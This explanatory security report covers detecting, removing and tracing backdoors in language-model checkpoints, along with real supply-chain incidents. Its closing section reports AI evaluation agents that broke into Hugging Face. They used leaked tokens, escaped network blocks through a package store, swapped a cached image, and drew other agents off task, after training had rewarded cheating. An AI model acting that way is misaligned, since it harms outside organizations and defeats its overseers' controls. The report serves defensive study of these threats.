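| Auditor | Edited checkpoints it called tampered | Clean checkpoints it called tampered | Clean checkpoints it called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on nearly all of the clean models. It rarely flagged one as edited and never labeled one clean. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labeled most of the clean models, but it also labeled 41% of the edited ones clean. The auditors missed more edits than the detector did, but their flags were much more reliable, which matters a great deal when backdoors are rare.

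### How many flagged checkpoints are really backdoored

Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor. This figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one. Suppose too that every backdoor is of the kind the detector can recognize. If the hub scans 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of them are backdoored and the detector flags about 91. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 9,670. Fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints have a backdoor. In general:

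$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}
$$

π is the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, the true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, only about 4% of the flagged checkpoints would be backdoored.

GPT-6 Astra's audits would do better, at about 7%, because *f* is much lower. That estimate depends on a single false accusation among 103 clean models, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Raising the detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more edits.

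A second check on the flagged checkpoints could help much more. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a checkpoint with its declared base, the model that its publisher says it came from. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression change the weights a little nearly everywhere, whereas their attack changes a few neurons a lot. They didn't measure this comparison's error rates, so the following rates are invented. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real edits among the flagged checkpoints and clears 99% of the false alarms. Of the original 100,000 checkpoints, about 87 real edits and 97 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the checkpoints still flagged would be backdoored.

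| Assumed share with a backdoor | Detector alone | Detector, then comparison with the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8% |

The comparison works best when the publisher claims to have changed nothing, because then any difference is suspicious. If the publisher claims only to have compressed the model, a buyer may be able to repeat the compression and compare the results.

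Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base is much less useful if the model has been fine-tuned. The backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted by fine-tuning probably change weights as broadly as benign fine-tuning does. Boisvert and colleagues tested a defense that makes a similar comparison, Watch the Weights, and it raised far too many false alarms. And if the declared base learned a backdoor from poisoned web text, a copy that matches it perfectly has the same backdoor.

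A negative result is also useful to a company about to install one checkpoint. If 1 in 1,000 checkpoints has a backdoor, passing the detector lowers the chance that this one does to about 1 in 10,500. That is a large reduction for a test that takes little effort, but it applies only to edits the detector can detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

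The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test *D* can distinguish the backdoored model *h̃* from an honestly trained model *h*:

$$
\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

The parameter *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows only polynomially in *n*.

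Their first proof applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only against a tester who can query the model but not see its weights. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer when an input contains a valid signature. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one, the tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do efficiently.

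The second proof holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler models. One example is random Fourier features, a method that passes data through many randomly chosen functions and then trains a simple classifier on the results. The attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, a tester would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard because it is linked to hard problems about lattices. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random units, under a different assumption.

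Neither proof covers a language model whose weights the tester can read. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their result allows any training method, provided the developer then obfuscates the network, which means scrambling its workings without changing what it computes. They extend the idea to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and their result compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one. Developers don't normally release obfuscated language models, so one on a public hub would already look odd.

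Undetectability also requires backdoored inputs to be extremely rare in normal use. The payments backdoor can't meet that condition, because ordinary requests activate it. An attacker who relies on the victim to supply the trigger therefore gives up cryptographic concealment. A company could well find such a backdoor by testing the model on its own repository names, file paths and server names. It should run these tests in a sandbox, with the same harness the agent will use once deployed.

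### What poisoning alone can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could get the same protection just by poisoning training data. The answer is no, for a simple reason. If training on a set of labeled examples *S* teaches the model to recognize triggers, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a recognizer too:

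$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)
$$

*V*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. *B* checks whether the trained model's backdoor activates on *x*. The backdoor activates on non-triggers at rate ε₀ and fails to activate on triggers at rate ε₁. The defender can therefore use *B* to recognize triggers about as accurately as the backdoor does. If a rule for triggers is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model to learn from poisoned data.

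Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

The proof doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or tampering with the randomness of training, which is how the 2022 paper's white-box backdoors work. It also assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which a company usually lacks before deployment. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators who have collected enough triggered sessions from the logs could train a recognizer to search for others.

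### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

One example is a program *P* that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, uses *P* to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then uses *P* again to add the two results, which cancels *u*. Each attempt uses *P* three times, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost always right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains very little, because the defender almost never runs *P* on that pair.

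The 2024 paper proves that similar methods neutralize backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Fixing a failing test in a payments repository has no such form, and nobody knows how to split that request into random, unrelated requests whose answers combine into the fix.

The 2022 paper suggests a cruder method of adding random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can defeat the noise by corrupting the model's answers for every input near the target. Rewording a developer's request before the agent reads it would have a similar weakness, because any useful rewording still has to name the repository.

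### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Checks on a file's history are much more exact than checks on its behavior, but they are also narrower. If a downloaded checkpoint's cryptographic hash (a secure checksum) matches the one its publisher announced, the file is identical to the publisher's for all practical purposes. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the hash. A provenance record, or signed manifest, can list the model's origins, earlier versions and rounds of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues mention two existing formats, AIBOM and C2PA, the second of which was originally for authenticating photos and videos.

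All of these reveal changes made after signing. As Zeng and colleagues put it, provenance doesn't establish that a model is safe. The next table assumes that the signing key is secure.

| Tampering | Signature check | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker publishes poisoned text before pretraining | Passes | Filtering the data, or inspecting the weights |
| Insider alters the weights before the developer signs them | Passes | Comparison with the checkpoint that the training run saved |
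| Third party reposts an altered copy as the original | Fails against the developer's signature | Comparison with the original |
| Third party signs its own altered version | Passes, under the third party's name | Comparison with the declared base |
| Intruder swaps the file after installation | Fails, if the company checks again | Monitoring of changes to the file |

A company that checks the signature only when it downloads the model will miss the swap in the last row, so the harness should check the signature every time it loads the model.

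Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues discuss a stronger kind of record, in which the developer proves mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to show that the random numbers were generated properly, because the group's own white-box attack tampers only with those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the method suits a customer who supplies the procedure and rents only the computing power. It wouldn't expose poisoned data, because a procedure followed correctly on poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

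A provenance record that lists the training data can help if someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned. The company can look up which of its checkpoints trained on that dataset and withdraw them, even if no scanner flagged them.

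## What incidents and deployed systems show

Researchers built all the backdoored models described so far. To see whether attackers had done the same, Matsuoka reviewed research papers, government evaluations, vendor advisories and incident investigations up to August 5, 2026. He found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released checkpoint. He treats this as a limit of the evidence he reviewed and doesn't claim that no such checkpoint exists.

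Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels:

- Level A: researchers build an attack and measure it under controlled conditions.
- Level B: a real product or released file behaves insecurely, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it or how common it is.
- Level C: investigators confirm a malicious file, or a compromise of a real system, outside the laboratory.
- Level D: someone asserts a capability or motive without a reproducible observation.

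Each level applies to one step of an attack, and levels for separate steps can't be combined. There is Level C evidence that attackers upload malicious files to model hubs and Level A evidence that backdoors work, but a backdoored model on a hub is a Level C event only if someone has observed the whole attack. *Sleeper Agents* is Level A, and by the same criteria so are the autumn's experiments with backdoored agents.

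### What an empty record can mean

A backdoor becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to the weights and publishes the finding. Even cruder attacks are hard to notice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber-evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had compromised real organizations. According to Matsuoka, two of the organizations Anthropic contacted hadn't detected anything. Tracing the cause is even harder with a backdoor, and a company that found one could replace the model without disclosing the backdoor.

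Suppose that *k* released checkpoints have backdoors, and that each one independently has a chance *d* of leading to a published, confirmed case. The chance of an empty record is then:

$$
P(\text{no confirmed case}) = (1-d)^k
$$

The table uses invented values of *d* and *k*.

| Chance that each backdoor leads to a confirmed case | 10 backdoored checkpoints | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
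| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |

The lack of recorded cases is therefore good evidence against large numbers of crude backdoors, but weak evidence against a few dozen careful ones. Backdoors may in fact be rare, because attackers have easier options. Matsuoka notes that ordinary malicious code is often more reliable than a learned backdoor, and attackers already distribute it through the same public hubs.

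### Malicious code in model files

Some model files, such as those saved in Python's Pickle format, can run code on the computer that loads them. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and Matsuoka describes one that gave an outsider remote control of the machine as soon as someone loaded it. Another security company, ReversingLabs, later found malicious model packages that had evaded the platform's scanning. In May 2026, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026), attackers impersonated OpenAI on the hub and supplied a loading script that installed credential-stealing malware.

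These real attacks confirm one part of the threat, which is that people download models from strangers and run them on machines worth attacking. But the attacks use conventional malware, and the weights beside the code may be ordinary. A file format that can't contain code stops this malware but doesn't protect against a learned backdoor. Loading the model on a machine with no credentials helps against both, provided the machine still has none when the agent starts work.

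Investigators can also count malicious code, but they can't yet count backdoors in checkpoints the same way. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 public "skills", add-ons that give agents new instructions or programs. The researchers ran the suspicious ones, had experts review them, and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about 1 in 630. One attacker was responsible for just over half of those.

PoisonGPT, from July 2023, is closer to a model backdoor, but it was a public demonstration, not an attack. Mithril Security, a French company, edited the weights of the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the original developer. The file needed no malicious code, so a malware scanner had nothing to detect. Mithril showed that a public hub would distribute altered weights under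 a misleading name. The model had no tools, and the payload was a false answer about history.

### Hostile files from trusted publishers

Attackers have also put hostile material into official releases. In July 2025, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The instruction told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Matsuoka reports that a syntax error kept it from running, so no security control stopped it. A limit on what the agent could delete would have contained the damage from a working version, and equally from a model with the same instruction in its weights.

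The Miasma campaign of June 2026 got much further. Miasma is a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) that steals credentials. On June 1, attackers published infected versions of Red Hat's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 packages in more than 90 versions and confirmed that they carried authentic provenance signatures. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, explains that the attackers had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added their own steps to the company's build process, so the signatures correctly recorded that Red Hat's system had built the packages.

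According to Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the registry accepted a release from any branch (a parallel version) of the project if the build script had the right filename. The attackers put a counterfeit script on temporary branches and never touched the protected main one. The provenance record named the temporary branch, so a customer who accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected the packages. But scanners that treated a valid signature as sufficient let the packages through, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

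An attacker who took over a model developer's release process could get altered weights signed in the same way. Miasma is evidence for that part of the threat, although it involved only code. It also suggests that customers need rules for what a provenance record should contain, as well as a check that the signature is valid.

Four days later, the worm reached Microsoft by another route. StepSecurity's Kurmi reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that an attacker used a previously compromised contributor's account to push one malicious change to the Azure/durabletask repository. The change added configuration files that ran a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, though many headlines misleadingly suggested that all 73 were infected. Expert Insights reports that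 Microsoft later restored them all after review and told a small number of customers that they might have downloaded affected content.

For the developer, this resembles a backdoor with an ordinary trigger, because opening a project is routine and nobody has to read a suspicious web page. But the mechanism is different, because coding tools let a project specify commands to run at startup and run them whatever model is in use. Deleting the configuration files would therefore have removed the attack, but replacing the model would not have.

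In the Claude Code setup described earlier, such startup commands run outside the sandbox for shell commands. The sandbox would therefore have done better against a backdoored model, whose shell commands do run inside it, than against Miasma. Keeping valuable credentials off the machine would have worked against both. GitHub's quick shutdown prevented further downloads, but it depended on someone recognizing a malicious file. A hub hosting a backdoored checkpoint might have no reason to act for months. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* notes that the shutdown also caused automated builds elsewhere to fail because they relied on one of the missing repositories.

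### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with production safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. The agents searched online for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

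They found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and uploaded datasets designed to exploit the company's servers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

The first-hand accounts give no evidence that the agents changed any hosted model. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said it had verified that its published packages were clean. Its later technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the evaluation, and that no other customer-facing models were affected. OpenAI's account of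 the intrusion describes stolen data and newly created repositories, but no altered model files.

The agents had opportunities that a different attacker might have used. One found 14 user tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access, which could well have been enough to replace the models in those accounts. Another modified a private Hugging Face code repository, proposed a change and got the company's automated build system to run a command that contacted an outside server. The change never reached a release.

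An agent inside OpenAI got an internal cache to store an image of its own (a packaged software environment) under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute. If the cache had held checkpoints, the same trick could have delivered altered weights to anyone who requested the model by name. Checking the file's hash before loading it would have exposed the swap.

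How the agents got out matters for the payments example, where the narrow setup lets the agent reach only an internal store of approved libraries. OpenAI's test environment had a similar restriction. Its store ran JFrog's Artifactory and could fetch packages from the internet for the agents. When OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection, an agent exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through the store. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later Artifactory update list eight vulnerabilities.

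That network block would probably have stopped a backdoor with one memorized command, but a backdoored model as capable as OpenAI's could have found the same way out. The narrow setup is therefore safer if the store has no internet connection of its own and staff add libraries from a separate machine.

Ordinary access checks stopped some of the agents. One that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's temporary credentials, but the cluster refused its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. Those refusals depended on the credentials' permissions, so they would have worked the same way against a model with altered weights. Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026). But Fortune reports that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates the action without performing it. The agents wanted test answers,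 whereas an attacker who wanted to destroy data would have left out the dry-run setting, so the lack of destruction is weak evidence that Hugging Face's controls would have prevented it.

Monitoring worked unevenly. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI's tools had flagged unusual network scanning by ExploitGym agents on June 27, almost two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Network activity triggered the alert, so an altered model that scanned the network would have triggered it too, and OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to stop the evaluation.

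Since the incident, OpenAI has tested whether its normal product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the production version of Codex and its system prompt cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. Those models tend to follow their instructions, and the result may not hold for a backdoored model, since Chen and colleagues' triggered models ignored explicit warnings in the prompt. OpenAI also found that a second model reviewing risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That safeguard could still work if someone altered the agent's weights but not the reviewer's.

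The incident offers some evidence about behavior stored in weights. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its environment, and that both became more common as training went on. No attacker planted these tendencies, and they had no secret trigger. Text also contributed. The agents left one another notes in Artifactory, and OpenAI thinks those notes drew other agents away from their assigned tasks. The intrusion is strong evidence of how much a capable model can do with a badly contained harness, but it isn't evidence about whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model.

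OpenAI's response would also have been appropriate for a backdoored model. By July 23, it had locked the weights of all the research models in that family and reported that the models were shut down. Two days later, it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On July 29, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. A company that had downloaded a backdoored model, compressed it and fine-tuned it for several teams could easily miss a copy in the same way.
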